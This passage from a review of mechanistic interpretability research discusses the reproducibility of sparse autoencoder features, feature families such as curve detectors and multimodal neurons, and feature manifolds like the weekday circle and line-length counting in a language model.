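A more basic worry is that an SAE might produce sensible-looking features from any network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activations.

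A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well it helped to identify the tokens on which the feature was active. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Common measures of reconstruction were often similar too. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the test does not always give high scores.

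The likely explanation is that text itself has a lot of structure. Each word is rare, and a random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. The explanation "fires on this word" is then correct, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every layer. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the network were building more abstract concepts.

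So high scores on these measures don't show that a trained network learned the features, though the features may still be meaningful. The same caution applies to groups of features. Features for "doctor" and "hospital" will tend to fire in the same passages even in a random network, because the words appear together in text. A random network is therefore a useful null model, a baseline that shows how much apparent structure would arise without training.

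### Different runs, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept even the order of the data the same. They paired the features of the resulting dictionaries and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder vectors did too.

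By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another dictionary responded to something unrelated.

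Small dictionaries agree much better across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of 15 features, which describe whole sentences, and found nearly all of them again with other seeds. Peng and colleagues compared three dictionary sizes. The networks and matching rules behind these figures differ, so the trend within a single source is more informative than the gaps between sources.

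| Source | Network | Features in dictionary | Shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini | 4,096 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

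This is a problem for a million-feature dictionary, but the features that fail to reappear may not matter much individually. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About a tenth were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, and their explanations were more likely to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely they fire.

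Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although many features still had good automatic explanations. Stability can therefore help distinguish a trained model from a random one where automatic explanations cannot.

How unstable features are depends partly on the method. In the GPT-2 experiments, plain ReLU dictionaries had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK ones. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a search for the best feature strengths on each input. Their dictionaries agreed 17.6% better between runs than the average of six SAE designs. The drawback may be some features that the network itself can't use, as Bricken and colleagues feared. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritise consistency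 and proposes a standard score for the agreement between two runs. Reporting such a score seems sensible whatever causes the disagreement.

### Many stable features are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of the reproducible features in transcoders are copies of single neurons. They compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with those of the neurons in the MLP that the transcoder imitates. Across 13 public transcoders, there was a distinct group of features that each closely matched a single neuron on both vectors. These neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for over half of all feature activity in late layers. They were nearly absent from the early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

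The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At most sizes, over half of the features that reappeared across seeds were neuron features. Enlarging the dictionary from about 32,000 features to a million only raised the number that reappeared from 9,800 to 22,000. Those 22,000 features are about 2% of the larger dictionary, and their number is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

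In the TopK transcoders, many of the remaining features had hardly moved from their random starting directions, but most of the working features in a JumpReLU transcoder had moved far. The neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between the transcoder and the MLP in how their outputs respond to small changes in the input.

Researchers still have reasons to prefer transcoder features to neurons. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but they responded to a mixture of things at weaker ones. Transcoders were also far better at picking out specific two-word phrases, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network itself represents such phrases as separate features.

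If the result holds more widely, another researcher would also find perhaps twenty thousand of the million features listed for a single layer, and much of the list could be arbitrary detail. This would shrink Olah's problem but not remove it, since fifty such layers would still have about a million reproducible features. It would also mean that researchers should look for organisation among these features first.

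### Is dictionary size a choice of resolution?

One reply is that dictionaries of different sizes describe the same thing in more or less detail. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters. A smaller dictionary would roughly summarise that set with fewer, less specific features. If so, the "correct" number of features matters less than it seems.

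Base64 fits this picture well, because the three narrower features together covered about the same tokens as the original one. The resemblance between a large dictionary's parts and a small dictionary's features also fits it well. Peng and colleagues also found that many features survive changes in dictionary size. About 59% of the features in their 512-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they compared, as did 73% of those in their 4,096-feature dictionary. Using a different seed changed these figures by at most two percentage points.

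Differences in resolution seem to explain how dictionaries differ on many common features, but not what dictionaries learn in general. If a small dictionary differed from a large one only in resolution, it would cover the same information in less detail, but the stitching experiments found small dictionaries that left some information out altogether. Absorption is also hard to describe as a change of resolution, because a general feature that fails to fire in arbitrary cases is not a coarser version of finer features. Nor can resolution explain why two dictionaries of the same size disagree.

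### Are groups more stable than their members?

Another reply is that the groups might reappear across training runs even when the individual features don't. Three perpendicular axes can locate any point in a room, and they would work just as well if tilted together. Similarly, two training runs could produce different axes for the same region of activation space, so their features wouldn't match even though the region was the same. Their features would also fail to match if each run divided the same continuous shape at different places.

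Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea by training SAEs on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature learned from the plane reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region. The main directions that summarised those from one run summarised those from another nearly as well.

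Although this is good evidence that instability isn't just noise, it is only weak evidence for the stable groups that meta-organisation needs. The shared region's effective size was about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A region that large can contain many different groupings, so finding it again doesn't show that any particular family or module would reappear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also suggests only that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent than individual features.

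Some evidence also suggests that groupings depend on how researchers make them. Bussmann and colleagues linked the same 49,152 GPT-2 features in two ways: by whether they shared a part, and by whether they resembled the same feature in a smaller dictionary. They adjusted the second method to give the same number of links as the first. Only 29% of the links were the same.

A direct test would apply one grouping method to several independently trained dictionaries and check whether features that fire on the same texts are grouped together each time. None of these experiments did that. Starting with features that recur across runs would help, and may reduce reconstruction quality only slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary further. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as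 a normal one.

Groups that passed such a test could still be wrong in the same way in every run. Plain ReLU dictionaries were the most stable in the GPT-2 experiments, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in dictionaries of that type too. A family of first-letter features could reappear in every run and still miss words like "short".

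## Do features come in families?

A feature family is a set of analogous features that differ in one or more variables, such as the orientation of a line or the language of a word. Olah called families the simplest kind of organisation imaginable, and they were one of his main reasons for hope. Most of the evidence comes from image-recognition networks, because researchers can rotate or recolour an image and see what changes inside the network.

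### What makes a set of features a family

Suppose v is an angle, and f(v, x) is how strongly the feature with angle v responds to an image x. Let R_g x be the same image rotated by an angle g. The features form an exact family if, for every image and every g,

f(v + g, R_g x) = f(v, x)

If the 0° feature responds to a photograph at strength 3, the 30° feature responds at strength 3 to the same photograph rotated by 30°. Mathematicians call this equivariance.

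The weights can follow the same pattern. If W(u → v) is the weight from the feature with angle u in one layer to the feature with angle v in the next, the rule is

W(u + g → v + g) = W(u → v)

so each weight depends only on the difference between the two angles. This rule is enough to pass a family on from one layer to the next. Rotating the image by g moves every response in the earlier layer along by g. The weights into feature v + g are the same as those into feature v, also moved along by g. Feature v + g therefore adds up exactly the same numbers for the rotated image as feature v did for the original. Anyone who knows one member of the family, its incoming weights and the rotation can work out all the others.

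Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, have one such family built in. They apply each neuron at every position in the image with the same weights, so researchers don't have to study its top-left and bottom-right versions separately. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, count this among their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who have to deal with tens of thousands of shifted copies of each feature. It is less obvious that a network would learn other families on its own.

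### Curve detectors

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, has a layer with ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether these neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. They took images that excited one of the neurons, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all ten. As one neuron's response faded, another's rose. Computer-drawn curves gave the same result, and the best of them raised a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference.

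Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response of a neuron in this family by several standard deviations, and some orientations had no dedicated neuron. Cammarata and colleagues partly attribute these gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network and found new curve features in several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature, and the double one weakened as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty. So some of the holes appeared only because researchers had been looking at neurons instead of features. Gorton offers these as examples and doesn't count how often a missing member turns up. (The extra features also raise the possibility that orientation, which varies continuously,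 is better described by one curved shape than by any number of separate detectors.)

### The weights rotate too

If two layers each had ten evenly spaced curve detectors, there would be 100 connections between them. Under the weight rule, we would need to describe only ten, one for each difference in angle, because the other 90 would be rotated copies.

Olah and colleagues found roughly this pattern in InceptionV1. Early curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, and these grids rotate with the detectors' orientation. The researchers illustrated the pattern with four detectors 90 degrees apart, picked for their clean weights and even spacing, so the typical fit is probably worse.

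Families can also begin or end between layers. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoother texture on the other. The network builds this family from features that have no orientation, by repeating one pattern of weights at different angles. A family can end when its members combine, as when curve detectors of every orientation form a circle detector, which has no orientation. Olah and colleagues compare this kind of repetition to one function copied throughout a program's code. A reader who recognises the copies has to understand the function only once.

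They also found families in which the same feature appears at different sizes (usually in different layers), in different hues, or in left-facing and right-facing versions. Two variables can interact. For example, a colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating it by 180 degrees swaps the two hues, and so does replacing each hue with its opposite. A table of every hue against every orientation would therefore list each detector twice.

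The researchers found these families by looking through neurons one by one, and people who do that can see patterns that aren't there. As a check, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons were forced to have 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several families they had already found in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur. The network was very inaccurate and the researchers judged the match by eye, but they could easily have found no match. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built artificial curve neurons by hand from what they had learned about how the natural ones work. The two sets responded similarly to drawn curves over a range of sizes and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence that people understood a family, but it covers only one, and the work on curves took months instead of the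 expected week.

### Why would a network learn copies?

One reason is that the task has the same symmetry. A photograph of a dog and its mirror image should get the same label. Suppose a network has learned this perfectly, so that mirroring the input never changes its output. Replacing every neuron in its first layer with a mirrored version would then leave the output unchanged for every image. Suppose also that two networks of this type can compute the same function only if they have the same neurons, possibly in a different order. The mirrored neurons must then be the original neurons reordered, so the layer already contained the mirror image of each of its neurons.

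*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a whole network is equivariant, and its function determines its weights in a suitable sense, then some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant. An experiment in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) fits this result well. The researchers trained a network to classify small photographs, with a loss term that encouraged it to give the same output for an image and its mirror image. When they mirrored and reordered the 128 filters in its second layer, the result was very close to the original set.

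The argument is weaker for language. Translating a prompt into French should roughly translate the continuation as well, so a good multilingual model has something like equivariance between languages. But translation is only approximate, unlike a mirror flip, and the theorem doesn't cover approximate symmetries.

### People, emotions and places

Some families have variables that no simple operation on the input can change. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons near the end of the part of CLIP that processes images. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Others respond to other famous people, and dozens respond to emotions. The researchers sorted such neurons by hand into families for people, emotions,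 regions, religions, holidays, brands and more.

These families are looser than the family of curve detectors. If we know that a neuron belongs to the person family, we can expect it to respond to photographs, drawings and the written name, but we can't predict what else it responds to. The Donald Trump neuron also responds to Mike Pence, and the Hitler neuron to German food. No transformation like rotation turns one person's neuron into another's, so we can't work out the weights of one from the weights of the other.

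Membership is also irregular. Every CLIP model in the study had an Australia neuron, but some had no UK neuron and apparently covered the UK with one for Europe. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. According to OpenAI's summary, the model could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, although the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. The model may have had a San Francisco direction, which an SAE could in principle find. A search through neurons can therefore miss members of a family.

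*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* estimates the size of one family, regional neurons, by checking whether the written words that most excited each neuron were place names. About 4% of the roughly 2,560 neurons in the main model's layer count as regional, which is around a hundred. A looser definition raises the share to perhaps 8%.

### Tokens in a language

The earliest example of a feature family in language models is in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which reported neurons that appeared to respond to "token X in language Y". A model needs to distinguish languages to handle a token like "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English. Olah later described these neurons as a simple family with two variables, X and Y. Bricken and colleagues found a hundred or so features for "the" in different contexts, which look like a similar family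 where the token is fixed and the context varies.

This shows that a pattern exists, but not how many combinations of X and Y have a feature or whether the French features connect to one another as the German ones do.

Models also don't seem to have a separate copy of every feature for each language. Anthropic compared the features active on English texts with those active on their French translations, dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. The overlap grew with the length of the text, and in paired paragraphs the last sentences shared more features than the first. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite, so the growth probably reflects shared meaning and not just stray activations. Anthropic's researchers think the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as the context gets longer.

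This brief, preliminary report covered two related languages, but it suggests that languages share many features for meaning. That would support Smith's worry about the example of 100 languages and 10,000 concepts. If English and French share one "dog" feature, there is no family of "dog" features. Families with one feature per language are more likely among features tied to particular words and spellings.

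### Transformed copies

In another kind of family, the members differ in how they relate to a shared feature. In a July 2025 note for Anthropic, Olah proposed that a feature X often has counterparts such as prev(X), which represents that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which makes the model produce output that would activate X.

The proposal gives a compact account of some attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. A previous-token head turns X on one token into prev(X) on the next. A copying head turns X into say(X). Together, these heads let a model continue a repeated phrase. Suppose each word is one token, and a novel that has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" has just reached "Mrs" again. The earlier "Dalloway" carries the feature prev(Mrs). An induction head on the second "Mrs" attends to that "Dalloway" because it carries prev(Mrs), then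 writes say(Dalloway), which makes "Dalloway" the likely next word.

With 50,000 token features, there are 2.5 billion ways to pair a feature on the current token with a previous-token feature on an earlier one. The induction head uses only the 50,000 pairs in which X matches prev(X), and one short rule describes them. This is the kind of simplification Olah hoped for, since it covers the connections as well as the features.

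Olah expected that the direction for each counterpart would often be a linear transformation of the direction for X. So if v is the direction for X, the direction for prev(X) would be Av, with the same matrix A for every X. The idea comes from *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), where Wattenberg and Viégas were interested in how a network could represent order. If a network adds a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the sum is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. But if it first multiplies one of the vectors by a matrix, and stores x + Ay, it can distinguish the two arrangements.

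An SAE trained on such sums would find two directions for each concept, v and Av. If A is random, these are nearly perpendicular, so nothing in the dictionary would show that they belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra directions echo features. A model with m concepts would appear to have 2m features, or 3m if it stored lists of three. Researchers who knew A could match every feature with its echo.

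The architecture makes this fairly plausible for prev(X). A head that always attends to the previous token multiplies that token's activations, y, by a fixed matrix, A, and adds the result to the current token's activations, x, which gives something close to x + Ay. Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that the match isn't exact. Networks rescale activations between layers, and a single head can write to only a small part of activation space, so it can't produce a clean prev(X) for every feature X. The case seems weaker for say(X), since getting from recognising something to producing it can take many nonlinear steps.

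Neither work tests the linear relation on a dictionary of features. In his note, Olah says he expects it to hold. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks behave this way, but they cite related evidence, including an SAE with a large set of features for predicted next tokens and signs that some relations between entities in language models are approximately linear.

To test this convincingly, researchers would have to fit A on some pairs of features and check whether it predicted others. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, A has nearly 17 million entries, and some matrix will send any 4,096 linearly independent directions exactly to any 4,096 targets, even random ones, so a perfect fit on that many pairs would mean nothing. Better still, researchers could read A directly from an attention head's weights and check whether it sends known features to their supposed echoes.

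If echoes are common, it could be dangerous to treat one member of a family as the whole concept when trying to control a model. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example in which a layer adds information about the previous token. A classifier for toxic text, trained on the activations at a neutral final word, might learn the echo direction Av. Removing Av to make the model less toxic would then leave the original direction v in place, and v could have a larger effect on what the model writes.

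### Can software find the families?

People found most of these families by noticing them, which would take too long in a dictionary with a million features. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) automated part of this work for the InceptionV1 layer that contains the curve detectors. Gorton made 32 versions of each image by applying 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip, and trained a variant of the SAE to reconstruct the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original image. Each feature's decoder vector therefore had 32 blocks, one for each version.

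Rotating the image corresponds to reordering the blocks. To compare two features, Gorton tried all 32 reorderings of one and kept the highest cosine similarity with the other, so that rotated copies counted as similar. The features fell into clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already proposed. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, whereas a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, as expected.

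Gorton reports that an ordinary SAE gave much less distinct families. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gorton compared the ordinary SAE's features by plain cosine similarity, which doesn't treat rotated copies as close. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the new features. The clusters also come from flattening the data to two dimensions, which can make groups look more separate than they are.

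Gorton had to choose the rotations and flips in advance, so the method can find which features belong together under a known transformation, but it can't discover that orientation is the variable that matters. A similar method might work for text, using translated sentences or sentences that differ only in tense, but researchers would still find only the families they had thought to look for. Searching for parallelograms among SAE features, like the one formed by "king", "man", "woman" and "queen", wouldn't require researchers to choose the variable in advance.

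The share of features known to belong to families varies widely between networks. Olah and colleagues thought that the vast majority of features in the early layers of InceptionV1 belonged to families based on rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. Rotated versions became less common in the middle layers. In CLIP, the region family makes up perhaps one neuron in 25, and the criteria for belonging to it are looser. For language models, the evidence consists of examples and a proposal, with no estimate of how much of a dictionary the families cover.

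How much the list can shrink also depends on how many values the variable has. If every feature had exactly two counterparts, prev(X) and say(X), a list of a million features would shrink to about 333,000 features and two rules, which is still far too long for one person to take in. Shortening the original list a hundredfold would require nearly every feature to belong to a family of about a hundred members.

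## Are some groups of features pieces of one continuous shape?

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 may be pieces of a feature manifold, one continuous shape in activation space that covers every orientation. Each detector would respond to part of the shape. If many features are pieces of manifolds, researchers could replace each set of pieces with a single shape and a note of what varies along it.

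### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months as points around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

If a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, the circle is

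f(θ) = r (a cos θ + b sin θ)

where r is its radius and each day has its own angle θ, about 51 degrees from the next. One number, the angle, locates any point on the circle, but the circle needs a plane to lie in, so it occupies two dimensions of activation space. Adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees. Saturday plus two lands on Monday without a special rule for the end of the week.

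Such a shape can still fit the narrower form of the linear representation hypothesis that Olah gave in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. Each day is still a direction, and the whole circle is like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features. Olah also suggested a way to tell one continuous feature from seven ordinary ones arranged in a circle. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the feature is continuous.

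Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the idea to a model of all of a layer's activations:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few manifolds present

Here mᵢ is a position on the i-th manifold, and fᵢ turns that position into a vector. For "It was 40 degrees on Tuesday", the sum would include one point from a temperature manifold and one from the weekday circle. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a ray. Bhalla and colleagues use this sum as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

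### How a model counts characters

The most detailed study of how a language model uses manifolds is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings.

This is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives text as tokens, which don't directly show their length in characters. It has to track five quantities: the length of each token, the number of characters so far in the line, the width of earlier lines, the number of characters remaining, and the length of the next word. In one of the study's prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line.

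In a dictionary of ten million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that respond to the number of characters in the line so far. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and usually two features are active at once. This overlap made the researchers suspect that the features were approximating a curve.

They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. The ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks, much as a few straight segments can approximate a bend.

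A curve that bends through six dimensions lets the model keep counts distinguishable. If the model stored the count along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Removing the curve's smaller bends, which can look like noise, would make nearby counts harder to distinguish.

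The shape also simplifies the next step of the computation. At newline tokens, the model stores the width of the previous line on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the newline when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves from at most about 0.25 to close to 1.

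One such head would not be enough, because its output is similar for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values it needs.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't, based on the sum of the two vectors. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from average activations. On real data, it ranks a random token that precedes a line break above a random one that doesn't about 91% of the time.

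Their interventions also gave strong evidence that the model uses the curve. Deleting the curve's subspace hurt the model's predictions a lot when the next token was a newline, and otherwise had little effect. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

The manifold makes the explanation much shorter. Ten features for the current count and, say, ten for the line width would have 100 connections to describe, but one rotation with an offset describes them all. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with the separate features a "complexity tax".

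Describing the ten features as one shape took researchers a lot of time, though, and they had to know the variable in advance. A computer can label every token with its true character count, but nobody can do the same for a vague concept like sarcasm. The ten features were also only one millionth of those in the dictionary.

### What an SAE does to a manifold

Someone who doesn't know the variable in advance has to start from the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold, all compatible with good reconstruction:

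- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of features spans the whole manifold. The same features are active everywhere on it, and their strengths give the position. Ideally, the group has no more features than the manifold has dimensions.
- **Shattering.** Each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold. Moving along it switches one feature off and the next one on.
- **Dilution.** Several features are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. The total is much larger than the number of dimensions, and many of the features are partly redundant.

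Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which each feature covers part of a manifold and the parts overlap. Similarly, neuroscientists have found that different neurons fire as an animal moves through different places.

Bhalla and colleagues first studied these possibilities on artificial data. They made 48 manifolds by taking six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on the data, letting between 3 and 25 features be active at once. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they chose the few features that best accounted for it and checked how much of it those features could reconstruct alone.

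The SAE captured manifolds best with about four active features. With fewer, it shared features among unrelated manifolds. With many more, it used redundant features for each manifold. Researchers choose the number of active features, so the same manifold can look like a compact group or a large scatter of features depending on that choice.

The researchers then tested five SAE designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each, on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, years and the formality of a sentence, and recorded activations from texts that varied one concept at a time. Averaged across the five designs, the results showed no compact capture, because adding features kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupied.

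Features for years show how confusing the pieces can be. Most of the SAEs had features that fired on years ending in a particular digit, along with features for the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features might never guess that it was part of a smooth curve representing time.

Bhalla and colleagues found that the features of their SAEs were only weakly similar overall, but the arrangement of points on a particular manifold matched closely across SAEs. Differences in tiling probably explain some of the instability between training runs, although this evidence comes from one layer of one model.

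### Putting the pieces back together

Similar decoder directions are a poor guide to which features belong to the same manifold, because two features that span a plane may be perpendicular. How often features fire together is also an unreliable guide, because a feature that is nearly always active fires with every other feature, and features that each cover a different piece of one circle never fire together.

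To get around this, Bhalla and colleagues first reduce each feature to a switch. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active on a token and to −1 if it isn't. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms point up or down. It assigns each combination of switches a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be on or off together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on. It is zero if, once we know the state of every other feature, knowing whether i is on doesn't help us predict whether j is on.

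That last property separates direct from indirect links. For example, features for "goalkeeper" and "referee" might fire together only because both accompany a feature for football. The two would be correlated, but the Ising model can couple each one to the football feature and set the coupling between "goalkeeper" and "referee" to zero.

Calculating the probabilities exactly would require a sum over every combination of switches, and 300 switches already have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The researchers instead choose the h's and J's that best predict each switch from all the others. The formula above implies that

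P(sᵢ = +1, given the rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ)))

which is easy to calculate. A penalty discourages couplings that the data don't support.

Next, they ignore the signs of the couplings and run a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks, which groups features that are strongly coupled to one another. Ignoring the signs matters because the pieces of a shattered manifold have strong negative couplings. Finally, they check that a few dimensions account for most of the variation in each group's activity, as we would expect if the group represents a low-dimensional shape.

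The signs of the couplings still help show how the SAE has represented the manifold. A small group with mostly positive couplings suggests capture, and a large group with mostly negative couplings suggests shattering. A large group with a mixture of positive and negative couplings suggests dilution, which makes the groups hardest to find.

On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds well, most clearly when about 8 to 16 features were active at once. On a Llama SAE with 32,768 features, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

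There is little evidence for preferring Ising couplings to other measures. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), with three features from each. That gives nine pairs of features that belong together and 27 that don't. Ising couplings separated the two groups well, but so did a simpler measure of how likely one feature is to fire when another does. Similarity between decoder directions and correlation between feature strengths both failed. The comparison therefore gives good reason to look at when features fire, but it hardly justifies the extra trouble of the Ising model.

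I also expect the method to struggle with rare features. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 100,000, they should fire together by chance about once in ten billion tokens. A sample of 500 million tokens, the number used to train the Llama SAEs, would probably contain no token on which both fire, whether or not the features exclude each other.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report trying Ising-style grouping and other methods on their own SAEs for vision models "without great success". Bhalla and colleagues themselves consider grouping after training a workaround, because features that belong partly to several manifolds make the pattern harder to see.

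### Dictionaries made of blocks

A more direct approach is to make the dictionary's basic unit large enough to hold a manifold. In June 2026, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced block-sparse featurizers, which replace single directions with blocks of several directions. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks

where D_g contains the b directions of block g, and z_g is a list of b numbers, which can be negative. In two of the three versions, the featurizer keeps only the K blocks whose lists are longest as vectors. (The other shrinks every block towards zero and drops those that reach it.) Only the number of active blocks is limited, so an active block can use all of its dimensions. The length of z_g shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the input lies.

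Grouping directions into blocks can shorten the description. If 60 of a dictionary's 30,000 directions are active, specifying which ones takes about 620 bits. If the directions come in 10,000 blocks of three and 20 blocks are active, specifying the blocks takes only about 205 bits. Larger blocks need more numbers to give the position inside each one, so there is a best size. For DINOv3, a large vision model from Meta, Fel and colleagues found that the total description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when they allowed blocks of 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

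On artificial mixtures of manifolds, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in a manifold, compared with about 53% for a single SAE feature. This comparison flatters the blocks, since one direction can't hold a circle however well the SAE works. Jerpelea and Ananthram made a fairer one by also grouping the SAE's features after training. They used 128 artificial features, half of them straight and half curved, and measured the share of each feature's variation that the best match recovered:

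| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features in groups, by two methods | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks still did better, especially when features tended to occur together, which misleads methods that group features by when they fire.

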